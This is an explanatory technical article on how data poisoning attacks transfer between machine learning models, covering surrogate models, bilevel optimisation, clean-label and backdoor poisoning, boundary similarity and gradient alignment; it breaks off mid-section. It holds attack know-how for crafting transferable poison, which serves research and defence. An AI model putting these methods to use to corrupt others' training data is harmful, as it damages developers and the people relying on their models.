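# How data poisoning attacks transfer between machine learning models

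## Poisoning, surrogate models and what counts as transfer

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. The attacker may add new examples, change existing ones, or change only their labels. The attack transfers when poison crafted using the attacker's own model, called the surrogate model, also corrupts a different model that the attacker has never seen, called the victim model. Someone else trains the victim model, unaware that the data is poisoned.

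Data poisoning predates the deep-learning boom. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms; work on poisoning spam filters followed in 2008. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) believed they were the first to test transfer, that is, whether poison crafted for one learning algorithm harms another.

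Transfer matters in practice because attackers can often reach the data but not the model. Developers scrape images and text from the web, and some services learn from user feedback. For example, PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, let users confirm or dispute its classifications. Many such services keep the details of their models secret, which would be a reasonable defence if poisoned data worked only on the model the attacker designed it for.

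### Training, decision functions and gradients

A classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, usually written together as $w$. A loss function gives each training example a penalty, small when the model labels it correctly and large when it does not, and training searches for the $w$ that minimises the average penalty. Many algorithms also penalise large parameters, which is called regularisation and favours simpler solutions. Training does not check whether an example is poisoned, so a poisoned example affects $w$ in the same way as any other.

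Training produces a decision function, which maps inputs to scores or labels. Suppose each email is a point on a sheet of paper, placed by how often it mentions money and how many links it contains. The decision function colours each spot on the sheet "spam" or "legitimate", and the decision boundary is the line where the colour changes. A linear classifier's boundary is always straight, but a neural network's can curve. Poisoning exploits the fact that adding or moving a training point can shift the boundary.

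The gradient of a quantity that depends on many numbers lists how fast the quantity rises as each number increases, and so gives the direction of steepest increase. Training reduces the loss by repeatedly computing the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ and taking a small step in the opposite direction. An attacker can also compute the gradient of their own objective with respect to the pixels of a poisoned image, to find which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

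### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a trained model err by changing its input rather than its training data. In one experiment that NIST describes, researchers fooled a classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs. A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training, and the model may later fail on ordinary inputs.

The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses one street-sign classifier to illustrate three goals of poisoning attacks. An availability attack lowers accuracy in general. The attacker adds training points that rotate the boundary between stop signs and speed limits, so the model generally misclassifies stop signs as speed limits. A targeted attack changes the model's output only on chosen examples. The boundary barely moves except around one particular stop sign, so overall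 accuracy doesn't reveal the attack. A backdoor attack ties the error to a trigger. The attacker puts a fixed pattern, such as a small yellow square, on some training images and labels them all as speed limits. The trained model then classifies ordinary signs correctly but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square for a speed limit.

Backdoor attacks therefore require more access, because the attacker has to alter both the training data and the input later given to the model. *MetaPoison* (2020), a paper on targeted poisoning of neural networks, uses this requirement to distinguish backdoors from its own attack, which needs no control over inputs to the model once it is in use. *Witches' Brew* (2020) points out that the extra access lets a backdoor attacker choose later which inputs the model fails on. A targeted attacker has to choose the target example in advance.

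Poison is clean-label if its label seems correct to a human, whatever the poison's purpose. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted a victim model to classify a particular photograph of a fish as a hook. They slightly altered the pixels in photographs of hooks and kept the label "hook", so a person checking the data would have no reason to object. A cruder method is label flipping, where the attacker leaves the input unchanged but gives it a wrong label. Attackers often can't do this because they don't control the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware collections, where an attacker can submit files but the labels come from anti-virus signatures or some other outside method.

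### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Most of the literature writes poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. Let $D_{\text{tr}}$ be the clean training data, $P$ the poison, and $\Phi$ the set of poisons the attacker can manage, given limits on how many points to add and how visibly to change them. Let $D_{\text{val}}$ be clean data on which the attacker measures the damage. For an availability attack the problem is

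$$\max_{P \in \Phi} \; L\big(D_{\text{val}},\, w^\star(P)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\star(P) \in \arg\min_{w} \; \mathcal{L}\big(D_{\text{tr}} \cup P,\, w\big)$$

The right-hand part is the inner level, where the victim's training picks the parameters $w^\star$ that minimise the training objective $\mathcal{L}$ on clean and poisoned data together. The left-hand part is the outer level, where the attacker chooses the poison $P$ so that these parameters perform as badly as possible on clean data.

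For a targeted attack, only the outer level changes. In Cinà and colleagues' version, the attacker minimises the sum of two losses, one on ordinary validation data with its true labels and one on the target examples with the labels the attacker wants the model to assign. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary data, and the second makes it misclassify the targets. The same formula describes a backdoor attack when a trigger is added to the target examples.

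The standard way to attack the outer level is gradient ascent. Start from an ordinary training point with a wrong label, work out how the validation loss would change if the point moved, nudge it, retrain, and repeat. The difficulty is that a poisoned point $x$ usually affects the validation loss only by way of training. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w L$$

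The factor $\nabla_w L$ is easy to compute. The other one is the shift in the finished parameters when the poison changes a little, and it takes a trick to get at. At the end of training the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $w$ is zero, and it must stay zero as $x$ moves. Differentiating that condition gives

$$\left(\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} = -\,\big(\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L}\big)\,\big(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}$$

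where $\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. For a small linear classifier this is fine. For a large network it is hopeless, since the time needed to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and the derivation assumes that training has reached its minimum almost exactly. Muñoz-González and colleagues got round this by running the training for a limited number of steps and then tracing the updates backwards. Even so, in 2022 Cinà and colleagues still counted a practical availability attack on deep networks as an open problem.

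Every term in these formulas depends on the victim's training data, training objective or final parameters. A white-box attacker knows the victim fully and can compute every term. A black-box attacker needs a stand-in for the victim because they lack its parameters and some or all of its design and data.

### The steps of a transfer attack

A surrogate is a model that the attacker trains to stand in for the victim's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) describe the usual sequence in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* The attacker collects data that resembles the victim's, ideally from the same source, and trains a surrogate on it. The attacker then solves the two-level problem using the surrogate's data, objective and parameters in place of the victim's, which produces the poison $\hat P$. This is a white-box attack on the attacker's own model.

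In the scenario of Zhu and colleagues, the attacker posts the altered images on the web and waits for a scraping program to collect them. Human labellers assign the images to their correct class, and the developer trains the victim model on them. The attacker never queries the victim model or sees its outputs.

The attacker's assumed knowledge varies between papers. Muñoz-González and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's training set but a different learning algorithm. Demontis and colleagues restricted the attacker much more, assuming knowledge of neither the training set nor the algorithm. NIST classes the intermediate cases as "gray-box" and calls transfer from a surrogate the most popular method for availability poisoning in that setting.

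Attack transfer is then the loss of the victim model after it has trained on poison made for the surrogate:

$$T = L\big(D_{\text{test}},\, w^\star(\hat P)\big)$$

The star marks the victim's parameters, which come from the victim's own training run on data that includes $\hat P$. Demontis and colleagues define transfer through the loss on clean validation data, because a loss is smooth and has gradients. However, they report their experiments as test error, the share of fresh examples that the victim misclassifies. For targeted attacks, the natural measure is how often the victim assigns the attacker's chosen label to the target example. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues reported success rates above 50% with poison making up 1% of the training set.

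### The comparisons that give the number a meaning

A victim model's error rate after poisoning means little without other error rates to compare it with. In a hypothetical example, a digit classifier misclassifies 5% of test images after training on clean data, 9% when the training set includes a batch of randomly mislabelled images, 18% when it instead includes the same number of images crafted on a surrogate, and 25% when those images are crafted on the victim itself.

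The victim model's error was 5% after clean training and 18% with the transferred poison, so the poison added 13 points. Random poison of the same size added 4 points, which leaves 9 attributable to how the transferred poison was crafted. A white-box attacker, with full knowledge of the victim, added 20 points, so the surrogate-based attack kept 65% of the damage. Some papers instead divide the raw errors, which here gives 18/25, or 0.72. That ratio somewhat overstates transfer because both errors include the victim's ordinary mistakes. Poison with no effect would still score 5/25, or 0.2.

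Random poison is the easiest comparison to leave out, and it can be the most informative. Muñoz-González and colleagues included it in a test on handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images and up to 60 poisoned ones. Their crafted poison almost doubled the clean error while making up less than 6% of the training data, and it did far more harm than the same number of random label flips. (The attack was on a known learner, so the result speaks for the crafting and not for transfer.)

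Poison crafted on a different model can do more harm than poison crafted on the victim, even though Demontis and colleagues introduce white-box attacks as an upper bound on the damage. In their poisoning experiments, the ratio of transferred to white-box error was sometimes above one. Their explanation is that gradient ascent stops at the nearest local peak of the attacker's objective, and a smoother surrogate may lead it past small peaks where it would otherwise get stuck. A white-box result therefore measures the damage found by one search procedure, and a better search might find more.

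Schwarzschild and colleagues benchmarked poisoning methods in 2020. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports their finding that many methods were weaker than claimed, even in white-box tests, when the network architecture, the optimiser or the data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) differed from the original set-up. So if poison crafted on a surrogate has no effect on a victim trained with augmentation, the two models may be too different, or the poison may not work under augmentation on any model. Only a white-box run under the victim's own training settings can distinguish between these explanations.

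The early results also call for caution because the experiments were small. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested transfer on spam and ransomware with 100 training examples and up to 20 poisoned ones, against two linear classifiers and a network with ten hidden neurons. Demontis and colleagues used 500 training digits and up to 125 poisoned ones. Both averaged over ten random splits of the data, so chance is less of a concern than the size of the training sets. A single point has far more influence among a hundred than among a million, and these experiments do not show how the same poison would perform in a large training set.

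### Why transfer is harder to foresee than in evasion

Evasion attacks also transfer between models, and researchers studied that first. The attacker's task is easier in evasion because the victim model already exists and its decision boundary is fixed, so an input changed to cross the boundary stays across it. The attacker may not know where the boundary is, but can often query the victim and train a surrogate to imitate its answers.

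When an attacker makes poison, the victim model has not been trained yet, so its decision boundary does not exist. The attacker has not seen most of the training data, and the poison itself will help shape the boundary. Zhu and colleagues give this as a main reason why transferable poisoning is hard, since the boundary of a model trained on poisoned data is less predictable than one that is unknown but fixed. Two models might agree on nearly every clean input and still respond differently to the same few poisoned points, so their agreement before the attack is only some evidence of how similarly they will respond to it.

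Demontis and colleagues found that poisoned digits crafted on simple linear models had little effect on random forests and neural networks. They suspect that these more flexible models can fit a few odd points individually without changing the rest of the boundary, while a linear model has to tilt the whole line to accommodate them.

The problem gets worse as more of the victim model remains to be trained. In fine-tuning, the developer often takes a pretrained feature extractor, the part of a network that turns an input into the vector the last layer uses to decide, and trains only a new last layer on the collected data. The poison can then change only that layer, and an attacker who has the same feature extractor can predict much of the resulting model. When the developer trains the whole network from a random start, the poison also affects the features. A poisoned image of a hook that was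 close to the fish in the surrogate's features may be far from it in the victim's.

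## What it means for two models to have similar decision functions

The usual explanation of transfer is that models trained for the same task learn similar decision functions, so an attack that works on one works on the others. Researchers developed this explanation for evasion attacks, where the evidence for it is fairly good. It is less certain for poisoning, partly because "similar" can mean at least six different things, and two models can be similar in one sense but not another.

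### Senses of similarity

In the weakest sense, two models have similar decision functions if they give the same labels to ordinary data. If the surrogate mislabels 2% of these inputs and the victim mislabels 3%, they disagree on at most 5%, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. Any two accurate models for the same task are therefore similar in this sense. But ordinary data fills only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and the models may still differ on the rest.

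A stricter sense is that their decision boundaries lie close together. To check this, start at an example, move in some direction until a model's label changes, and compare the distances for the two models. One can also compare gradients, by asking whether the loss of both models rises in the same direction from a given input. (For poisoning, the relevant version is gradient alignment, which compares the surrogate's and the victim's gradients of the attacker's objective.)

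Two networks may also have similar internal features, meaning that their feature extractors place the same inputs close together. The altered hook photographs of Zhu and colleagues depend on this similarity, which two networks can lack even when they assign the same labels. Models may also share starting parameters because their developers fine-tuned the same pretrained network, as often happens with language models.

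Labels, boundaries, gradients and features all describe a trained model, but a poisoning attacker needs to know how the model would have turned out with different training data. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park et al., 2022) treats a learning algorithm as a function that takes a training set and returns a model, so the architecture, optimiser and data augmentation are all part of the algorithm. If $A_S$ is the surrogate's algorithm and $A_V$ is the victim's, then comparing the boundaries of models trained on a clean dataset $D$ means comparing $A_S(D)$ with $A_V(D)$, whereas whether poison $P$ transfers depends on $A_S(D \cup P)$ and $A_V(D \cup P)$.

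Shah and colleagues also offer a way to measure how an algorithm depends on its data. They train models on many random subsets $S'$ of a training set and record each model's output $f(x, S')$ on one test example $x$. They then fit a linear formula to the results:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x, S')] \approx \theta_x \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S'}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{S'}$ is a vector of ones and zeros marking which training examples were in the subset. Each number in $\theta_x$ estimates how much one training example matters to the output on $x$. To compare two algorithms, the method computes $\theta_x$ for each and removes from the first vector the part that points in the same direction as the second. The remainder describes how the first algorithm relies on training examples in ways the second does not.

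Even small design choices led to differences between networks. In one comparison, the networks differed only in learning rate (the size of each training step) and batch size. Adding a small window-like pattern to random images raised average confidence in the label "truck" by 7% in the networks with the smaller learning rate and by 2% in those with the larger one. Pretraining made a bigger difference in networks trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Adding a yellow patch raised confidence in "landbird" by 12% in networks trained from scratch but lowered it by 4% in pretrained ones.

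### The argument from similar boundaries to transfer

Spelled out, the usual explanation needs four premises before it reaches poisoning:

1. The surrogate and the victim are both accurate on the same task, so they give the same labels to nearly all ordinary inputs.
2. Models that agree on ordinary inputs have decision boundaries that lie close together.
3. If two models' boundaries lie close together, an altered input that fools one also fools the other.
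4. What holds for altered inputs also holds for altered training data.

Given the arithmetic above, the premise about ordinary inputs is safe to assume, but it only covers average behavior. A targeted attack may depend on a single target example, and two models that agree on 95% of inputs may still disagree on that one. The remaining premises are more doubtful.

### How close the boundaries lie

The classic evidence on decision boundaries comes from *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017). An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered for an evasion attack. The experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and three kinds of model: logistic regression (a linear classifier), a support vector machine and a neural network.

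Nobody can map a boundary in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so they measured it along straight lines from each test digit $x$. They used three directions:

- The legitimate direction runs towards the nearest test digit of a different class.
- The adversarial direction runs towards an adversarial example made from $x$.
- The random direction runs towards a random input that the model puts in a different class from $x$.

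Along a direction $d$, the distance to a model's boundary is the smallest step that changes the label:

$$m_d(f, x) = \min\{\varepsilon > 0 : f(x + \varepsilon d) \neq f(x)\}$$

The gap between two models is then $|m_d(f_1, x) - m_d(f_2, x)|$. A small gap is hard to interpret by itself, so it was compared with the distance from the digit to the boundary.

For most pairs of models and most directions, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the data to the boundary. In the legitimate direction, the logistic regression's boundary was about 4 units from a digit on average, and the other models' boundaries were within 1 unit of it. (Distances are Euclidean, with each pixel running from 0 to 1.) Between two neural networks in the adversarial direction, the distance was 1.64 and the gap 0.32. An attacker who has to cross both boundaries therefore needs a step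 of about 1.96 on average, and the attack in the experiment took steps of 5. Training the victim to resist adversarial examples increased the gap to 0.63, which was still small compared with the attack's step.

The same pattern appeared on DREBIN, a collection of Android malware. The exception was the support vector machine, which produced much larger gaps in the adversarial direction when it was the surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the way their program split the ten-digit problem into separate yes-or-no problems led the attack in a different direction.

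They also counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which changing an image of a digit would fool a model. For two simple fully connected networks, an average of about 44 directions fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of those also fooled the victim. For two convolutional networks, the type more common for images, about 15 directions fooled the surrogate and about 2 of those also fooled the victim. So the overlap between two networks can be large or small, even on a task as easy as reading digits.

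However, models that agree on ordinary inputs don't always have close boundaries, and the same paper gives a counterexample. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then changed two pixels at the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

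The product of the two pixels is now negative for every 3 and positive for every 7. A linear model can't use the product, because neither pixel carries any information alone, so it still relies on the shape of the digit. The quadratic model relies on the product. Small changes could still fool each model. Altering the strokes fooled only the linear model, and altering the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both. The task is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. It still refutes the premise as a general rule, because it shows that two models can label the ordinary data correctly for entirely different reasons.

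Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, had already compared boundaries on a harder task. They took five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They changed a photograph of an anemone fish in two directions, one along the gradient of a network called VGG-16 and the other random and perpendicular to it, and plotted the labels that each network gave. The region where the label stayed correct had much the same outline for all five networks. The plot covers only one photograph and two directions out of many thousands.

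The gradients of the same networks were nearly perpendicular. Averaged over the photographs, the cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The networks can still have similar boundaries, because a gradient describes the slope at the starting image, and the boundary lies some way off. The size of the change also mattered. When Liu and colleagues altered pixels by typically 1.2 to 1.6 on a scale of 255, the other networks still classified 84–100% of the images correctly. When they altered pixels by about 23, that fell to 5–39%. Random noise of about the same size left every network at least 66% correct, so the direction mattered too. For an evasion attack to transfer, the change seems to need a roughly suitable direction and to go well past the surrogate's own boundary.

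### Two objections from evasion, and a reply

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) argued in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* that the closeness of two models' decision boundaries can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions, while attacks can transfer better in one direction than the other. Images altered to fool a network called DenseNet-121 also fooled VGG-13 in 58.7% of cases, but images altered to fool VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 in only 15.9%.

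Other work has tied the asymmetry to properties of the individual models. Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, found asymmetric transfer even between two models of the same architecture, and attributed it to the different sizes of their gradients. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) adds another factor, the smoothness of the surrogate, meaning how steadily its loss changes as the input changes. Training a surrogate on mildly altered inputs makes it much smoother and only slightly reduces its gradient similarity to the victim. With stronger alterations, the smoothness levels off while the similarity keeps falling, which may be why transfer improves at first and then gets worse.

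The other objection concerns targeted evasion, where the attacker wants the model to give a particular wrong label. (In poisoning, "targeted" means that the attacker chooses which test example the model gets wrong.) If two models had nearly the same decision function, they should make the same mistakes. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, images altered to cause any mistake on one network also caused mistakes on another 61–95% of the time, but images altered to receive a chosen label from one network received that label from another only 0–4% of the time.

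The survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, suggests that this happens because different models form similar regions for each class but arrange them differently. Two maps might show the same borders for France but put different countries on the other side. The same route would then leave France on both maps, but it might lead to Spain on one and Poland on the other. The plots by Liu and colleagues fit this explanation. Near the original photograph, the networks' regions matched, and the three most closely related networks even shared their first wrong label, "orange". Further out, the labels differed between networks.

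An attacker can partly overcome this by using several surrogates. When Liu and colleagues altered images to get the chosen label from four networks at once, a fifth network gave that label 11–46% of the time. These images were more heavily altered, but altering images more heavily with a single surrogate had not produced a similar improvement.

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, reply to both objections by looking at one example at a time. Let $x$ be an ordinary input and $x'$ its altered version. The alteration fools the surrogate if $x$ and $x'$ lie on opposite sides of one of the surrogate's boundaries. It transfers if $x$ and $x'$ also lie on opposite sides of one of the victim's boundaries. Whether it transfers depends on nothing else about the two models, including how similar their boundaries are elsewhere.

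An attack can transfer from one model to another but not the other way, because the two models' boundaries can lie at different distances from the same input. Suppose that, in some direction from a photograph, model A's boundary lies 1 unit away and model B's lies 1.5 units away. An attacker with model A moves the image by 1.2, which is enough to fool A but not B. An attacker with model B has to move it by more than 1.5, say 1.7, and fools both. The gap between the boundaries is 0.5 whichever model is the surrogate, but only the attack made with B transfers. Swapping the models usually also changes the direction of the attack, since each attacker uses their own surrogate to choose it. The large gaps that Tramèr and colleagues found from their support vector machine may be an example of this.

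A misclassification transfers if $x'$ falls outside the correct class's region in both models. For a chosen wrong label to transfer, $x'$ must also fall in that label's region in both models. Even if the two models have close boundaries around the correct region, that doesn't guarantee this.

I think the reply is correct, but it comes close to restating what transfer means. It identifies where to compare two models without predicting whether they will agree there, and similarity of design is a poor predictor of that. When Katzir and Elovici altered digits to sit just past their surrogate's boundary, the alterations fooled networks of the same design 8% of the time on average and random forests 74% of the time. The victim's design still matters with newer attacks. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), one attack succeeded 89.1% of the time against MobileNet, a compact convolutional network,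 but 23.7% of the time against ViT-B/16, which uses the quite different transformer architecture. The best of three attacks compared there succeeded only 50.7% of the time against ViT-B/16.

### The same boundary, moved by different amounts

Poisoning, unlike evasion, moves the victim's decision boundary. Whether poison makes the victim misclassify a particular input therefore depends on where the boundary would have been without the poison and how far the poison moves it. The evidence from evasion attacks concerns only where boundaries are, not how far they move when the training data changes.

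A small example shows how much this leaves out. Suppose each input is a single number, and the training data has class − examples at −3, −2 and −1 and class + examples at 1, 2 and 3. Two learners each pick a threshold and label everything below it − and everything above it +. The mean learner puts its threshold midway between the means of the two classes, and the median learner puts it midway between their medians. On the clean data, the mean and median are both −2 for class − and both 2 for class +, so both learners put the threshold at 0. Their decision functions are identical for every possible input, a closer match than any experiment on real models has shown.

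Now an attacker adds one example at 10 with the label −. The average of class − becomes $(-3-2-1+10)/4 = 1$, so the mean learner's threshold moves to $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$, and the learner misclassifies the + example at 1. The median of class − becomes −1.5, halfway between the two middle values, so the median learner's threshold moves to $(-1.5+2)/2 = 0.25$, and the learner still classifies all six clean examples correctly.

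Moving the poisoned example further out makes the difference clearer. If it lies at $p$, the mean learner's threshold is $(p+2)/8$, which grows without limit as $p$ increases and passes the + example at 1 once $p$ exceeds 6. The median learner's threshold is 0.25 for any $p$ of −1 or more. An attacker whose surrogate is a median learner would therefore see no benefit in moving the example from 0 to 10, and might never find the poison that harms a mean learner. An attacker whose surrogate is a mean learner would find that poison easily, but it would fail on a median learner.

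Two models can therefore have equal decision functions on clean data but differ in their vulnerability to poison, so reasoning about altered inputs does not generally carry over to altered training data. The example is a toy, and statisticians have long known that one extreme value can move an average arbitrarily far while barely changing the median. A similar effect may explain the weak transfer that Demontis and colleagues found from linear to more flexible models.

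Testing how each learner responds to changes in clean data, as Shah and colleagues do when they train on random subsets, would not reveal the difference here. The average of any one, two or three of the − examples equals their median, and the same is true of the + examples. Both learners therefore choose the same threshold on every subset that contains both classes. They differ only once the data includes a point unlike the rest, which an attacker is free to add. A test of similar response therefore has to include the sort of changes an attacker would make, which makes it much harder to run without knowing the attack.

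### Whether transfer needs similar models at all

Similarity on clean data isn't enough for poison to transfer, and the same toy example suggests that it isn't necessary either, once the attacker can add more poison. The table gives each learner's threshold and its errors on the six clean examples as the attacker adds more points at 10 with the label −.

| Poisoned points | Mean learner: threshold | Mean learner: errors | Median learner: threshold | Median learner: errors |
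|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2, with the example at 3 on the threshold | 3.25 | 3 |

With three poisoned points, half the points in class − are poisoned, and the median learner suddenly does at least as badly as the mean learner. The two learners respond very differently to a small amount of poison, but enough of it harms both.

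Mass label flipping does the same to models with much less in common. If an attacker flips the labels of 600 emails chosen at random from a training set of 1,000, half of which are spam, a perfect spam filter will disagree with 600 of the training labels, while a filter that gets every email wrong will disagree with only 400. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so it favours the filter that is always wrong. This applies to a linear classifier, a decision tree or a neural network, however different their boundaries, features or gradients. The attacker needs no surrogate, because the poison relies only on these methods fitting their training labels.

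With fewer flips, the differences between learners matter again. Suppose the attacker flips 100 of the 1,000 labels at random. A method that copies the label of the most similar training email will be wrong about a tenth of the time, because about a tenth of the labels it copies are wrong. A linear classifier with few parameters and plenty of data can average out most of the flips. Both methods might have been equally accurate before the attack.

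Some evasion attacks also work on dissimilar models without a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues averaged images of the digit 3 and images of the digit 7, then shifted each test image by a fixed distance of 4 in the direction from its own digit's average to the other's. A person could still read the digits easily. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

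They also worked out two conditions under which such a shift should succeed. Write a classifier as $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ turns the input into features and $w$ weighs them. First, $w$ must point roughly from the average features of one class to those of the other. Second, shifting the image must move its features in that same direction, without moving them too far in other directions. The linear model, the quadratic model and the fully connected network met both conditions. The convolutional network did not meet the second, which fits its smaller loss of accuracy, though it still misclassified 24% of the shifted images. All four models depended on the difference between the class averages, which an attacker can compute from the data alone.

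Mass flipping requires control over most of the labels, which attackers seldom have, and a developer who tests the model on a few hundred trustworthy examples will notice the damage immediately. An attacker who can change only 1% of the data and wants the damage to go unnoticed has to choose the poison far more carefully. That choice depends on how the surrogate responds to small changes in its training data, so the poison transfers only to the extent that the victim responds in the same way.

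## Gradient alignment between surrogate and victim

Demontis and colleagues proposed gradient alignment as a measure of how similarly a surrogate and a victim will respond to the poison. It is the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients of the attacker's objective. They derived it for evasion attacks, where the algebra is short, and then extended the argument to poisoning. In their experiments, alignment correlated strongly with the success of evasion attacks but only weakly with that of poisoning attacks.

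### The gain from following the surrogate's gradient

Let $\ell(x)$ be the victim's loss on an input $x$. The attacker changes the input by $\delta$, a list of small changes to its numbers, and wants the loss to rise. Near $x$ the loss behaves almost like a straight slope, so

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the victim's gradient at $x$. The dot product $\delta \cdot g$ multiplies each change by the slope for that number and adds up the results.

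Suppose the attacker's budget limits the length of $\delta$ to $\varepsilon$. With the victim in hand, the attacker would choose the $\delta$ that makes $\delta \cdot g$ as large as possible. With only a surrogate, they have to use $\delta \cdot \hat g$ instead, where $\hat g$ is the surrogate's gradient at the same input. For a step of fixed length, the dot product is largest when the step points the same way as the gradient. So the attacker spends the whole budget on a step along $\hat g$:

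$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g}{\lVert \hat g\rVert}$$

Putting this step into the victim's loss gives the gain from the transferred attack:

$$\Delta\ell = \hat\delta\cdot g = \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert} = \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, and $\cos\theta$ is the gradient alignment. For a white-box attacker the two gradients are the same, so $\cos\theta = 1$ and the gain is $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. For an attacker with a surrogate, the gain is $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$.

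For example, suppose an input has two numbers, the budget is 0.5, the victim's gradient is (3, 4) and the surrogate's is (1, 0). The attacker adds 0.5 to the first number, which raises the victim's loss by 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A white-box attacker would add 0.3 to the first number and 0.4 to the second, which would raise the loss by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5. The ratio of the two increases is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

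Only the direction of the surrogate's gradient matters, so a surrogate with gradient (100, 0) would also raise the victim's loss by 1.5. A surrogate with gradient (4, −3) would leave the loss unchanged, because that gradient is perpendicular to the victim's. One with gradient (−1, 0) would lower the loss by 1.5.

The cosine is the right measure only when the budget limits the length of the change. Many attacks on images instead limit the change to each pixel, and the best step then moves every pixel by the full amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. If the surrogate's gradient in the example were (1, 0.1), its cosine with the victim's gradient would be only 0.68, but the signs would all match. The attacker would therefore raise both numbers by 0.5 and gain 3.5, as much as a white-box attacker could.

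### From moving an input to moving a training point

For poisoning, Demontis and colleagues keep the argument and replace the loss. Now $x$ is a poisoned training point at its starting position, $\hat\delta$ is how far the attacker moves it using the surrogate, and the loss is $L$, the victim's loss on clean validation data after training:

$$T \approx L(w^\star) + \hat\delta\cdot\nabla_x L$$

Combining the chain rule with the earlier formula for the shift in the trained parameters gives

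$$\nabla_x L = -\,\big(\nabla_x\nabla_w\mathcal{L}\big)\,\big(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_w L$$

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla_w L$ measures how fast the validation loss rises as each trained parameter changes, so it shows which changes to the model would do harm.
- $(\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L})^{-1}$ measures how easily the parameters move. If the training objective curves steeply around its minimum, a small pull hardly shifts them.
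- $\nabla_x\nabla_w\mathcal{L}$ measures how the poisoned point's pull on each parameter changes as the point moves.

The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient of its objective. (In some models, such as the kernel support vector machines described below, training points are part of the finished formula. The poison then also affects the validation loss directly, which adds another term.)

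All three factors depend on how the victim learns, so two models can have quite different poisoning gradients even on the same data. Suppose a learner estimates a single number $w$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\sum_i (w-x_i)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,w^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The training data is nine clean values of 2 and one poisoned value at 12. The validation loss is $L=\tfrac12(w-2)^2$, since the right answer is 2. Training gives $w = 30/(10+\lambda)$. The three factors are $w-2$, $1/(10+\lambda)$ and $-1$, so

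$$\nabla_x L = \frac{w-2}{10+\lambda}$$

Without regularisation, $w$ is 3 and the gradient is 0.1. The estimate is too high, so the attacker should raise the poisoned value further. With $\lambda = 10$, $w$ is 1.5 and the gradient is −0.025. Regularisation has pulled the estimate below 2, so the attacker should lower the poisoned value.

The two gradients point in opposite directions, so their alignment is −1. If the attacker uses the regularised learner as the surrogate and lowers the poisoned value from 12 to 2, the surrogate's estimate falls to 1 and its loss quadruples, from 0.125 to 0.5. But the unregularised victim now has ten values of 2 and gets exactly the right answer, so the attack has removed the victim's error. Nobody would regularise so heavily in practice, but the example shows that regularisation can change both the size and the direction of a poisoning gradient.

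### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues define three measures, which apply to both kinds of attack. One of these, gradient size, is the length of the victim's gradient, $S = \lVert g \rVert$. It is the white-box gain per unit of budget and does not depend on the surrogate. Strong regularisation tends to make it smaller. In a support vector machine, for instance, the poisoning gradient is proportional to the weight that training gives the poisoned point, which is larger when regularisation is weak.

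Gradient alignment is the cosine from the derivation:

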